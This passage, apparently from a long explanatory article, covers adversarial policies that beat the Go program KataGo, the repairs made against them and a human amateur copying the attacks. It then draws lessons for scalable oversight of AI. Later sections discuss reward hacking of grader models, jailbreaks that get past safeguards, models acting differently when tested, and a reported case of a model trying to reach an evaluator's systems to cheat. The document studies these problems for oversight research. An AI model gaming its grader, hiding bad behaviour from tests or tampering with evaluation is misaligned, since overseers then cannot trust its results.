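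The test doesn't measure strength, though. A program that played like a solid professional and made no mistakes an amateur would avoid could pass the amateur version and still lose to Shin in an even game.

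## The same player against repaired programs

David Wu began repairing KataGo in December 2022, two months before newspapers reported Pelrine's wins. Over the next year and a half, the research group trained new adversaries against the repaired networks, and Pelrine studied their games as he had studied the original adversary's. He beat KataGo again, but he needed more than 20 attempts to win with one of the new attacks, and another worked only when KataGo didn't search.

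### Training on rings

KataGo already had a method for training on rare positions. According to Tseng and colleagues, about 14 percent of its self-play games start from prepared positions, including difficult corner sequences that self-play seldom produces. Wu added positions with rings, which he wrote by hand based on the adversary's strategy. KataGo then played both sides from these positions. Whenever a ring that the network had rated as safe died, training on the result led the network to rate similar rings as less safe.

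At first only 0.08 percent of self-play games started from a position with a ring. Go players online then found other arrangements of rings. Wu added these, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

The network needed several hundred million training steps before the original adversary's win rate fell dramatically. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that by May 2023 a KataGo network playing without search beat that adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games. The unrepaired network had lost every such game. A later network, playing with search, no longer lost to the original adversary.

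### New adversaries against the repaired networks

These results show only that KataGo could now handle one fixed opponent. The original adversary's training had ended before the repair, so it couldn't adjust. The researchers then resumed its training against repaired networks to test whether the weakness itself was gone.

Wang and colleagues were the first to retrain the adversary, in 2023, and it won 47 percent of its games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained two more adversaries against the December 2023 network. One builds rings with a distinctive pattern of stones inside, which the group calls a double cut. The other uses the gift attack, which doesn't involve a ring. In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng's group trained another adversary against the May 2024 network, and it builds unusually large,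 elongated rings.

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Extra training, GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Retrained original | 4,096 | 47% | 1,155 |
| December 2023 | Double-cut ring | 4,096 | 65% | 1,098 |
| December 2023 | Double-cut ring | 65,536 | 27% | 1,098 |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | About 1,700 |
| May 2024 | Large ring | 4,096 | 75% | 293 |
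| May 2024 | Large ring | 65,536 | 56% | 293 |

The last column counts only the training added to an existing adversary. The double-cut and large-ring adversaries started from the retrained adversary of 2023. The gift adversary started from an early stage of the original training, before the ring became the main strategy, because the researchers wanted it to explore.

Wu's February 2024 additions worked well against the attacks they were based on. Against the May 2024 network, the double-cut adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65 to 3 percent, and the gift adversary's fell from 91 percent to zero in 200 games at 512 visits. The large-ring adversary then beat this network after 293 GPU-days of further training. KataGo's entire training from the last unrepaired network to the May 2024 one took about 18,400 GPU-days, though only a tiny part of that went into rings.

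The large-ring adversary also beats the December 2023 network, and does so more often than the double-cut adversary when KataGo searches deeply. So the fact that the large-ring attack took little compute to train doesn't mean that KataGo was getting easier to beat. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the double-cut adversary learned slowly because it trained against a long series of opponents and had happened upon a narrow strategy that was hard to improve.

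The repaired networks had apparently learned to judge certain kinds of ring, not rings in general. The variants are much the same to a person, and someone who can defend against one can almost certainly defend against the others. Still, the training did make the attackers' task harder. The double-cut adversary builds nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, while the original adversary's shapes varied more. Tseng and colleagues think the variety shrank because fewer shapes worked after the training.

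### How the gift attack works

The gift attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. Its simplest form needs three neighbouring points in a row, with a KataGo stone on the middle point and the other two empty. An adversary group that should be dead surrounds the left and middle points, and KataGo's own stones surround the right one.

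1. KataGo plays on the left point, so that it now has two stones in the row. This is the gift.
2. The adversary plays on the right point and captures both stones.
3. KataGo would like to play in the middle again and capture the adversary's new stone. But the board would then look exactly as it did before the gift, so the move is illegal.
4. KataGo has to play elsewhere, and the adversary fills the middle point. This connects its stones and leaves an eye on the left.

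If the adversary's group already had an eye, it now has two, so the dead group is alive. To prevent this, KataGo only had to leave its stone alone or connect it by playing on the right.

KataGo's training included the superko rule, and its network receives the moves the rule forbids as input. The gift would gain nothing even without the rule, and nobody has explained why the network favors it.

*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, follows one of the adversary's wins. KataGo's estimated chance of winning reached 98 percent by move 24. KataGo first offered the adversary two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless, and then did so repeatedly. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, so another such offer there would save the adversary's group. KataGo made that offer at move 344 and another on the left side at move 366. The adversary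 won by 10.5 points.

Wu later found that older KataGo networks also misjudge positions from the gift adversary's games, so the repair probably didn't cause this weakness. The earlier patch against early passing did create a new weakness.

### Pelrine's attempts

Pelrine tried to reproduce all three attacks on the December 2023 network, again without computer help during the games. He also attacked a program the group had built on a vision transformer, a different kind of network.

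| Attack | Opponent | Opponent's visits | Result | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | KataGo, December 2023 | 1 (no search) | Won, 10 March 2024 | Some, number not given |
| Gift | KataGo, December 2023 | 256 and 512 | No win | Several |
| Double-cut ring | KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Won, 19 May 2024 | At least 20 |
| Large ring | KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Won, 4 July 2024 | 2 |
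| Ring | Transformer program | 65,536 | Won | Not given |

The December 2023 network needs about 64 visits to surpass the best humans, so it was well above human level in ordinary play when he beat it with rings. It played without search when he won with the gift attack, so it was not well above human level in those conditions.

### Why the gift attack failed against search

Pelrine had little trouble getting KataGo to make gifts when it played without search. He found it harder to stay close enough in points for a gift to decide the game, and some of his early attempts failed because he was too far behind. In the game he won, he played White and prepared three places where KataGo might give him two stones.

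He also had to leave KataGo few threats. If KataGo makes a threat that its opponent has to answer, those two moves change the board, so recapturing no longer recreates an old position. When KataGo first offered two stones at move 177, it could also threaten to capture four others, so Pelrine didn't take the two yet. Later gifts at moves 193 and 215 brought two of his groups back to life, and KataGo resigned shortly afterwards.

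At 256 and 512 visits, he again built the right shapes and kept the rest of the board stable, but KataGo never gave him the two stones. Tseng and colleagues think it makes that mistake only when its search is balanced in a particular way. If there are valuable moves elsewhere, KataGo plays those. If there are none, it predicts that its opponent will take the two stones, searches the moves that follow and finds the disaster. The disaster is always only a few moves away, so a modest search is enough once it covers those moves.

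The range between too little and too much attention to the gift narrows as the number of visits increases. A person can't see how KataGo divides its search among possible moves. The adversary can query KataGo's network and has played a huge number of games against it, but even its win rate drops sharply above 1,024 visits. This is a hypothesis based on a handful of failures, but it fits the results of both the person and the program.

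Rings give the attacker more control because a player can lengthen the gap between KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture and the capture itself without knowing what KataGo is examining elsewhere.

### A threat with two purposes

The double-cut attack was the hardest to copy, although it also uses a ring. Pelrine had to arrange the opening so that KataGo would leave room for the inner group, get KataGo to make an eye for its ring, and then produce the double cut inside. He managed all of this in many attempts, but KataGo still defended in time.

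In the game he won, he played Black and had an outline of the inner group by move 47. The ring was nearly complete at move 232, much later than in his games against the unrepaired programs, where he had usually surrounded the whole ring before move 160. He then made waiting moves until KataGo attacked the inner group, which let him complete the double cut at move 266.

A second threat finally made the difference. KataGo's ring had a tail, a string of stones that Pelrine could cut off. At move 277 he filled one of the ring's liberties and threatened to cut off the tail at the same time. If KataGo had connected the tail, it would have lost the entire ring. It played elsewhere, and Pelrine captured the tail. KataGo could then have saved the rest of the ring by capturing part of the inner group, and it would still have been well ahead, but it played elsewhere again. Pelrine filled another liberty,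 and the ring was lost.

Against the original KataGo, threatening something else at the same time had usually been a disadvantage. Here it made the last threat look like an ordinary move, because capturing the tail was worth so many points that a player would have wanted to do it anyway. KataGo made the same mistake when given 4,096 visits in the critical position, so the win didn't depend on the low setting of 512.

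The adversary doesn't seem to use double threats of this kind. It may exploit blind spots too subtle for a person to notice in the game records, or its strategy may contain an element that Pelrine missed. Either way, he had to add an idea of his own to make the attack work.

### A larger ring

Pelrine found the large-ring attack much easier to learn. The main idea takes only a few words to explain, and its effect is visible on the board. The inner group has to be big, but not so big that KataGo can invade it or connect the ring to its other stones.

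He also wanted the groups around the ring to have many liberties, so that KataGo would have to start capturing one of them early, and he wanted the ring to have an eye. The adversary's wins show that an eye isn't necessary, but it had helped in some earlier attacks, perhaps because the network rates a group with an eye as safer.

By move 106 KataGo had outlined a large ring, and Pelrine began to surround it three moves later. KataGo threatened to free the ring at moves 172 and 180, but Pelrine had walled it in by move 191. KataGo had its last chance at move 232, when it could have attacked one of the surrounding groups and forced a stand-off in which neither that group nor the ring could capture the other. This would have given it time to capture a different group. It played another move, and Pelrine captured the ring at move 253.

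He needed three attempts to win with the large ring at 4,096 visits, compared with more than 20 for the double cut at 512 visits. One win isn't enough to establish his success rate. If his chance with the large ring had been only one in 21 per game, he would still have won at least one of three games about 14 percent of the time. The large-ring game also came last, after he had gained a lot of experience against the same network. But KataGo was searching eight times as much, which should have made it harder to beat. Tseng and colleagues are probably right that a person can learn the large ring more easily.

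The large-ring adversary had trained against the May 2024 network, but Pelrine played the December 2023 network because the group wanted to compare the attacks on the same opponent. His win therefore doesn't show that a person can beat the newer network, which had trained on positions from the double-cut attack. The adversary's 75 percent win rate at 4,096 visits suggests that a person might be able to, but nobody has published such a game.

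### A different network instead of a repair

All the strong programs known to have the flaw used convolutional networks, so Tseng and colleagues built one that used a vision transformer instead. The transformer has 16 layers and divides the board into squares of two by two points. The program learned from self-play the same way KataGo did. Training took 563 GPU-days, a small fraction of what KataGo needed.

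Three commissioned games against professionals gave an idea of the transformer program's strength. It beat Yilun Yang (7-dan), lost to Ryan Li (4-dan), and then beat Li in a rematch. Li had won the first game after playing the "flying dagger", a notoriously complicated corner opening, and he agreed to avoid it in the second. Early versions of KataGo also had trouble with this opening until Wu added positions from it to the training. The transformer program's training included neither such positions nor prepared rings.

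After further training, the original adversary beat the transformer program in 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits. *Vision transformer* also reports Pelrine's win. By move 56, his square inner group was loosely surrounded. He gave the groups outside the ring plenty of liberties and began to fill the ring's liberties around move 176. After move 208, the program could no longer save the ring.

Tseng and colleagues call this the easiest of the attacks that Pelrine copied, even though his opponent used far more search than KataGo had in the other games. But the transformer program was weaker than KataGo for the same amount of search, and the group estimates that it was about as strong as a top professional with the settings it used against him. It was also his only opponent in these games that had never trained on ring positions. His success against it is therefore not evidence about whether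 such training works, but it does show that replacing the network is not enough by itself.

As the transformer program became stronger, it also became more vulnerable to the original adversary. The same happened to a small convolutional program that the group trained for comparison, but at a lower level of strength, so transformers may have a slight advantage against rings.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

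The group also tried a more thorough repair than Wu's. Starting from the unrepaired KataGo network, the researchers alternated between training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the new KataGo. In its training rounds, KataGo played 18 percent of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself. The share against the adversary was far higher than in Wu's training because the researchers were more willing to sacrifice some ordinary playing strength. After nine rounds, KataGo was about 107 rating points weaker than the original at 4,096 visits.

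KataGo learned each defence quickly. The nine defensive rounds took 282 GPU-days in total, while the attacking rounds took 5,114. With at least 16 visits, KataGo could usually beat every adversary it had already trained against. But the last adversary, trained after the final defensive round, still won 59 percent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536.

The group separately trained two more adversaries, which had less success against deep search. They won 81 and 91 percent of their games at 512 visits, but only 4 and 5 percent at 4,096. All these adversaries used rings, but they varied details such as the size of the inner group and its position on the board.

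Tseng and colleagues report no human games against this program. The last adversary's results suggest that the program could have a weakness for a person to exploit even at high visit counts, but finding a version of the attack that works without a computer might take many attempts.

### What the repairs changed for a human attacker

Before the repair, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, so his true win rate was very unlikely to be much below 68 percent. Against repaired KataGo, he needed more than 20 attempts to win once with the double-cut attack. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance was probably below 17 percent. The two opponents weren't the same and he was learning as he went, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

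He is known to have beaten a repaired KataGo at up to 4,096 visits, compared with 100,000 for the original. This comparison is weaker because the group doesn't say how many games he needed at 100,000 visits, or whether he tried the repaired network above 4,096. After the large-ring game, the group thought people could probably beat deeper search too.

The repair also made knowledge of the original attack less useful. In 2023 anyone could learn the attack from published games and try it on several programs. To play against repaired KataGo, Pelrine studied new adversaries, each of which took hundreds or thousands of GPU-days to train. There is no record of a 5-kyu player or another ordinary amateur beating these later networks with a ring.

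People also made some discoveries without a new adversary. The players who pointed Wu to further ring positions had found them on their own, and Pelrine came up with the double threat himself. A strong amateur who understands why KataGo misjudges rings can look for variants that its training didn't cover. The repair made this search longer and the games harder to win, but players could still use the general idea.

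### KataGo since 2024

Pelrine's game of 4 July 2024 appears to be the latest published human win against a repaired KataGo by capturing a ring. Shin Jinseo won his match against KataGo two years later in a different way. In the second game, according to 羊城晚报, he chose the flying dagger opening to settle a large part of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to make up for his two-stone handicap. He then protected his lead and won by 4.5 points. Capturing a large ring usually wins by far more than that or makes the program resign.

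KataGo itself has changed considerably. Its training site lists a larger type of network from May 2024 and two strong new ones from March and April 2026, which a contributor called hzy trained with support from the company ZhiziGo. By July 2026, volunteers had contributed more than 95 million training games. The March network was trained mostly on KataGo's public data, which probably included many of the same ring positions used to train its predecessors.

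The site's update notes cover size, speed and playing strength, but don't mention rings. Its ratings don't measure how well the networks handle rings either, because they come from games between KataGo networks, none of which was trained to exploit the others.

In the summer of 2026, KataGo also released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells computer analysis of Go games, switched its servers to the strongest of them. It promises customers fewer misreadings of complicated fights but makes no claim about rings. The group's own transformer program had the flaw, but it had never trained on ring positions, and KataGo's new networks may well have.

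Tseng and colleagues judge a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers to be more robust than a convolutional one, but still vulnerable. They cite an experiment by Ju and colleagues, from an early version of the paper that still had "Defense against Adversarial Policies" in its title. No human attacker took part in that experiment.

A large transformer or mixed network trained on many ring positions might therefore defend better than any KataGo that Pelrine faced. Nobody seems to have published a test of such a network against a newly trained adversary or a skilled human attacker. The newest KataGo network with published results against an adversary trained to beat it is still the one from May 2024.

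## What the episode shows about weaker overseers

Pelrine had no realistic chance against KataGo in an ordinary game, yet he showed that it makes a mistake most amateurs would avoid. This matters to AI researchers because they expect to depend on *overseers*, people or weaker systems that judge or correct a stronger one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes *scalable oversight* research as the search for procedures that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one.

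The Go case suggests a hopeful argument about such overseers:

1. A weaker party can direct a machine search that finds flaws in a stronger system.
2. A person can understand what the search finds.
3. That person can then demonstrate the flaw without the machine's help.
4. So people can oversee a system without being as strong as it is.

Wang and colleagues conclude only that trained attacks like theirs may be an important tool for uncovering flaws that are hard to find. The argument's conclusion covers much more than finding flaws. Its three premises are all true for the original ring attack, but they fit the later attacks less well.

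### How well the premises hold in Go

The claim about machine search has the best support. Nobody on the team played at KataGo's level, and the adversary program played like a novice. But the team was weaker than KataGo only at Go. It had machine learning experts, KataGo's own training software, and about a tenth of the computing power used to train KataGo. A group of strong amateurs without these resources would probably not have found the ring, since KataGo's many users had missed it for three years.

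A search can also miss flaws. The first adversary found only the passing trick, and the second found the ring after the researchers had blocked that trick. Neither search found the gift attack, although older KataGo networks also misjudge the positions it relies on. So if an overseer's search finds no flaws, the system may still have some.

People quickly understood the original ring well enough to use it. They were much less sure why the networks misjudged it, which matters more for repairing the networks than for attacking them. The double-cut ring was harder to understand, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that even Pelrine missed part of how it works. But the large ring that came next was easy to explain, so later flaws are not always more obscure.

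The gift attack is the clearest exception to the claim that a person can demonstrate the flaw alone, because Pelrine never got it to work against KataGo with search enabled.

This failure may not matter much for oversight. Anyone who knows the rules can replay one of the adversary's wins and see that KataGo gave away two stones and lost. A person's unaided win is useful mainly as a test of understanding, because it shows that the attack rests on an idea that works in new positions, as it did when Pelrine played Leela Zero, rather than on one memorised sequence.

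### A score that nobody can dispute

Whether the same approach works for current AI models, such as those that write text and computer code, depends on several conditions that Go met unusually well. One is a reliable score. The rules of Go determine the winner, and an automatic search can learn from that result alone. Wins from the passing trick could be disputed, but a captured ring of stones counts under any rules. KataGo also could not influence the scoring except by playing.

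Some tasks for AI models come close to this. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) reports contests between language models of different ability. In one, a model hides a fault in a computer program, and automatic tests confirm that the program normally works and that the fault is real. But in another, a simulated AI tries to escape from its company's control, and a third language model narrates the events and decides whether it escaped. An attacker trained on that verdict might just learn to tell stories that convince the narrator.

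A capable model may also try to interfere with the scoring itself. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, once misconfigured a test of hacking skills so that nobody could solve it. The model under test tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. The institute counts such attempts with a monitor that may miss some, so it treats the totals as lower bounds. These counts are much less certain than the result of a Go game.

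Overseers can sometimes find a system's errors without knowing the right answer, by checking whether its judgements are consistent. Tseng and colleagues built a ring position on an 11 by 11 board in which Black was winning. Their transformer program, searching with 512 visits, gave White a 79.9 percent chance of winning on average. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, White's estimated chance fell to 1.7 percent. A Go player who knows that the swap should hardly matter can tell that one of the estimates is badly wrong, even without knowing who is winning.

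An overseer could likewise ask a language model the same question in two ways. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, though the conflict doesn't show which. The check also misses any error the model makes both times.

### A frozen copy and a million games

The adversary could query a fixed copy of KataGo as often as it liked. Anyone can do the same with an AI model whose weights are public, but many of the strongest models run only on their developers' computers, where the developer can change the version, add safeguards or block a suspicious user. Tseng and colleagues suggest similar defences for Go programs that would update the target while an attacker is still looking for weaknesses.

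Such a defence would also hinder outside overseers, unless the developer gave them a fixed version to test. UK AISI has this kind of access to some models before their release. Independent researchers often have to use whatever version is public.

Results from one version of a program may not apply to the next. Late in its training, the pass adversary still beat the final KataGo network almost every time when that network didn't search, but its win rate against an earlier network had fallen to around 22 percent. The ring weakness was more general and was shared by many versions of KataGo and several other programs. An overseer can't know in advance which kind of flaw a search has found, so the overseer has to test for the flaw again in each new version.

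The search for the ring also took about a million games. A search on that scale is practical when each trial is a short question to a chatbot. But many current models work as *agents*, carrying out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. If each trial took an hour, a million trials would take 114 years on one copy of the model, or about six weeks on 1,000 copies running at once. A large company could do that, but most other overseers could not.

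Shorter or simpler trials would be easier to run, but they may hide the flaw. Wang and colleagues also had their adversary play on smaller boards, where games are shorter. It beat KataGo with the ring on boards of at least 12 by 12 but didn't build rings on smaller ones. An overseer who had tested KataGo only on the popular 9 by 9 board would have missed the flaw.

### A target that does not know about the test

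KataGo plays to win every game and doesn't distinguish tests from ordinary games, so its behaviour against the adversary was a fair sample of how it would play against any opponent who made the same moves.

Overseers can't assume this with a language model, which may be able to tell from a task's wording or set-up that it is a test.

How much this matters depends on the kind of flaw. KataGo lost to the ring while playing as well as it could, and a warning that it was being tested would not have helped it count liberties. A search could also find a blind spot like this in an AI model that suspected a test, because being careful would not prevent the mistake.

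A search might find no bad behaviour in a model that behaves well only because it suspects a test, although the model would behave badly in ordinary use. Go provides no evidence about this case, since a Go program has no reason to play differently when someone is watching. The success against KataGo is a reason to expect that weaker overseers can find a stronger system's errors, but it is little evidence about whether they can find out what the system would do if it believed nobody was checking.

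### An expert who can read the records

A Go record contains every move, and anyone with enough knowledge of the game can follow it. Pelrine was far weaker than KataGo, but he knew how groups live and die, so he could see that a ring KataGo treated as safe was dead. People had this knowledge long before Go programs existed. In a field where an AI model relies on things that no person understands, overseers might see the decisive mistake without recognising it.

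Records of an AI model's work include its actions and, for many models, reasoning it writes before acting. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses *monitorability* to mean how well people can tell from such records what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. It warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. Overseers can still read much of what current models do, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from UK AISI's tests of unreleased models that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

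The Go episode suggests that readable reasoning helps overseers but isn't always necessary. Pelrine never saw KataGo's reasons for a move, but he recognised the flaw from seeing the same kind of group die in game after game. If an AI model's flaw shows up as clearly in its actions, an expert may be able to recognise it even when the model's written reasoning is missing or misleading.

Complete records are also not enough on their own. KataGo's users had a huge number of readable games, but hardly any contained a large ring of stones in danger of capture. The adversary produced game after game in which KataGo failed in the same way, so Pelrine knew where to look. When AI models handle millions of tasks, a machine search may help a human expert most by producing many examples of a rare failure.

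### Finding a flaw, showing it and correcting everyday judgements

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes oversight as auditing models before release, monitoring them during use and investigating incidents afterwards. The work on KataGo resembles an audit because the researchers took a copy of the program, looked for a serious flaw and found one.

The team could also convince other people that the flaw was real. If an amateur tells KataGo's users that a group is dead while KataGo puts its own winning chances at 99 percent, the users have good reason to trust KataGo. But if the amateur plays on and captures the group, they can see that KataGo was wrong. KataGo's developer confirmed the flaw and began to train against it, and players outside the team repeated the attack.

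Correcting a stronger system's everyday judgements is much harder. If Pelrine could overrule KataGo's moves during normal games, he would often disagree with it, and when he did, he would nearly always be wrong.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how badly this could go. Let $q$ be the share of KataGo's moves that are serious mistakes, $d$ the share of those mistakes that the overseer catches, and $f$ the share of good moves that he wrongly overrules. The share of his interventions that are justified is then

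$$\frac{q\,d}{q\,d+(1-q)\,f}$$

Suppose one in 1,000 of KataGo's moves is a serious mistake, and the overseer catches 90 percent of the mistakes but overrules 5 percent of the good moves. In 10,000 moves, he corrects nine mistakes and replaces about 500 good moves with his own. Fewer than 2 percent of his interventions are justified, and KataGo would almost certainly play better without him.

Now suppose all ten mistakes in those 10,000 moves involve a surrounded ring, and he intervenes only when he sees one. If he still catches nine of them but wrongly overrules only one good move in 2,000, he makes about five unnecessary interventions, so about 64 percent of his interventions are justified. This improvement comes from knowing where his judgement is more reliable than KataGo's, not from playing Go any better.

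An overseer can therefore use a known flaw to correct a stronger system in a narrow set of cases. This doesn't help with flaws that nobody has found yet, and it doesn't make the system safe from variants of a known flaw. *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) found that such variants kept appearing after each repair.

The test for human-robust programs relies on an all-knowing observer to choose when a human steps in. Ordinary use has no such observer, so the overseer has to notice without help that one judgement among thousands needs attention.

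AI tools might provide some of that help. *Confirmation bias* cites work from 2022 in which people working with a model answered questions better than either did alone. It also notes that other researchers found the benefits depend heavily on the task.

### Contests between weaker and stronger language models

Engels and colleagues measured this kind of everyday oversight directly. In each of their four contests, an overseer tries to catch or resist an opponent that is usually more capable. They had many pairs of language models play, and gave each model one Elo rating as overseer and another as opponent. They then compared both ratings with the model's general ability, as measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models.

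In three of the contests, overseers gained more from greater general ability than their opponents did. The exception was the contest in which a model hides a fault in a program. More capable models won it more often because they more often wrote a fault that worked, not because they hid the faults better.

The researchers used these results to estimate how well a chain of overseers would do. A trusted model first oversees one that is slightly stronger. If that goes well, people trust the stronger model and let it oversee the next one, and so on. The whole chain works only if every step does, so with $n$ steps the chance of success is

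$$P = p_1 \cdot p_2 \cdots p_n$$

where $p_1$ is the chance that the first step succeeds, $p_2$ the chance for the second, and so on. Five steps that each succeed 90 percent of the time give a total of only 59 percent. Smaller steps make each one easier, but they also add more chances to fail, so Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each contest. The table gives their estimates for a final model that is 400 points stronger in general ability than the first overseer.

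| Contest | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate has the best figure of the four contests, but a judge there would be right half the time by flipping a coin. In the other three, the chain fails in more than five out of six cases, and the estimates get worse as the gap in ability grows.

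These figures are rough because they come from straight lines fitted to the contest results and assume the trends continue without levelling off. The researchers also told the models to misbehave, and the hidden faults were often obvious to a person. But the results are broadly consistent with the invented example with Pelrine and KataGo, in which a weaker judge without special knowledge does badly.

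Pelrine's 14 wins out of 15 seem to contradict this, since he was probably far more than 400 points weaker than his opponent in ordinary play. Preparation most likely explains the difference. He had studied the results of a long search for weaknesses in a copy of nearly the same program, while the overseers in these contests met their opponents without any such search. It would be useful to repeat the contests with overseers who know a specific weakness of the opponent in advance. Judging by the Go result, they should do much better where that weakness matters and no better elsewhere.

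### The same flaws in the hands of attackers

Everything that allowed a weak overseer to expose KataGo's flaw would also allow a weak attacker to exploit it. Wang and colleagues stress this risk at least as much as the benefit to overseers. They point out that an attacker could develop a method on an open system and then use it on a closed one, as people did in Go when they used the ring against the closed-source program FineArt.

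Nobody gets hurt when a Go program loses, but Gleave and colleagues worry about systems that trade automatically on financial markets or run critical infrastructure, where criminals would have a strong motive to look for similar weaknesses. In 2023 they considered it unwise to use AI in any setting where security is critical.

Showing that a system has a flaw can conflict with protecting the people who depend on it. The Go community learned from the same game records that the flaw was real and how to exploit it. The researchers told KataGo's developers about the ring in December 2022, but newspapers reported Pelrine's wins before the repair worked reliably even against the original adversary. If a system controlled something important, an overseer might have to keep the best evidence secret until the repair worked, and outsiders would have to take the finding on trust.

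It is also unclear how far the result applies beyond Go. Because KataGo had seemed an unusually hard target, Wang and colleagues took their success as a sign that many other systems are vulnerable too, though they acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues give reasons to expect Go programs to be easier to defend than other systems. An attacker in Go can only make legal moves, programs learn to deal with opponents by playing the game, and resisting attacks doesn't in principle conflict with playing well. They argue that if robust programs are this hard to build for Go, they will probably be even harder to build for open-ended tasks.

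The safeguards on language models have become much stronger without becoming secure, rather like the repaired versions of KataGo. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* noted that testers could still get around the safeguards of every system they had examined. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way past a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between two generations of models.

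*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks succeed much less often once the target is more capable than the attacker. If this pattern continues, weak attackers will become less dangerous, but weak overseers will also find fewer flaws. The Go adversary was an exception, since it beat a target far stronger than itself. It had trained against that one target for a million games, which probably made up for its lack of general ability.

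### When the weaker system is the grader

The system that the overseers are trying to train can also exploit a flaw. Developers can't have people rate every answer a model gives during training, so they often train a second model, a *reward model*, to predict people's ratings. The main model then learns to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. Gleave and colleagues warn that if the reward model has weaknesses like KataGo's, the main model can earn high ratings by exploiting them instead of doing the task well.

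Suppose the grader gives an honest, useful answer 8 out of 10, as a careful person would, but gives a strange kind of answer 9.5 when a person would give it 2. If the main model occasionally produces the strange answer by chance, training rewards it more than the honest one, so the model produces it more and more often. This can happen without anyone intending it, just as the adversary learned to build rings without being told to.

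The conditions that make Go a poor guide for human overseers often hold when one model grades another during training. Training treats the grader's rating, a single number, as final. The grader is often a frozen copy for long stretches, the main model can try huge numbers of answers, and the grader doesn't detect that it is under attack. No expert has to read the records, because the main model can exploit a flaw that nobody understands. A training run can therefore give the stronger model nearly the same opportunity the researchers gave their adversary.

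Gleave and colleagues drew this conclusion by analogy and did not test it with Go programs. A reasonable reply is that developers can correct the grader with new human ratings of the main model's latest answers, and can penalise the main model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Exploited flaws would then make training slower and more expensive, but the developers would catch them before they did much harm.

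The nine rounds of attacking and defending KataGo support part of this reply, because defending against a known adversary took little time or compute. But new adversaries kept beating KataGo, so a grader might need to be corrected repeatedly.

The researchers could always tell when KataGo needed another round of training because it lost the game. Developers can do the same only if people recognise bad answers. When a task is too difficult for people to judge, the grader could give a strange answer the same high rating as an excellent one, and the people checking the grader's work might not be able to tell the two answers apart.
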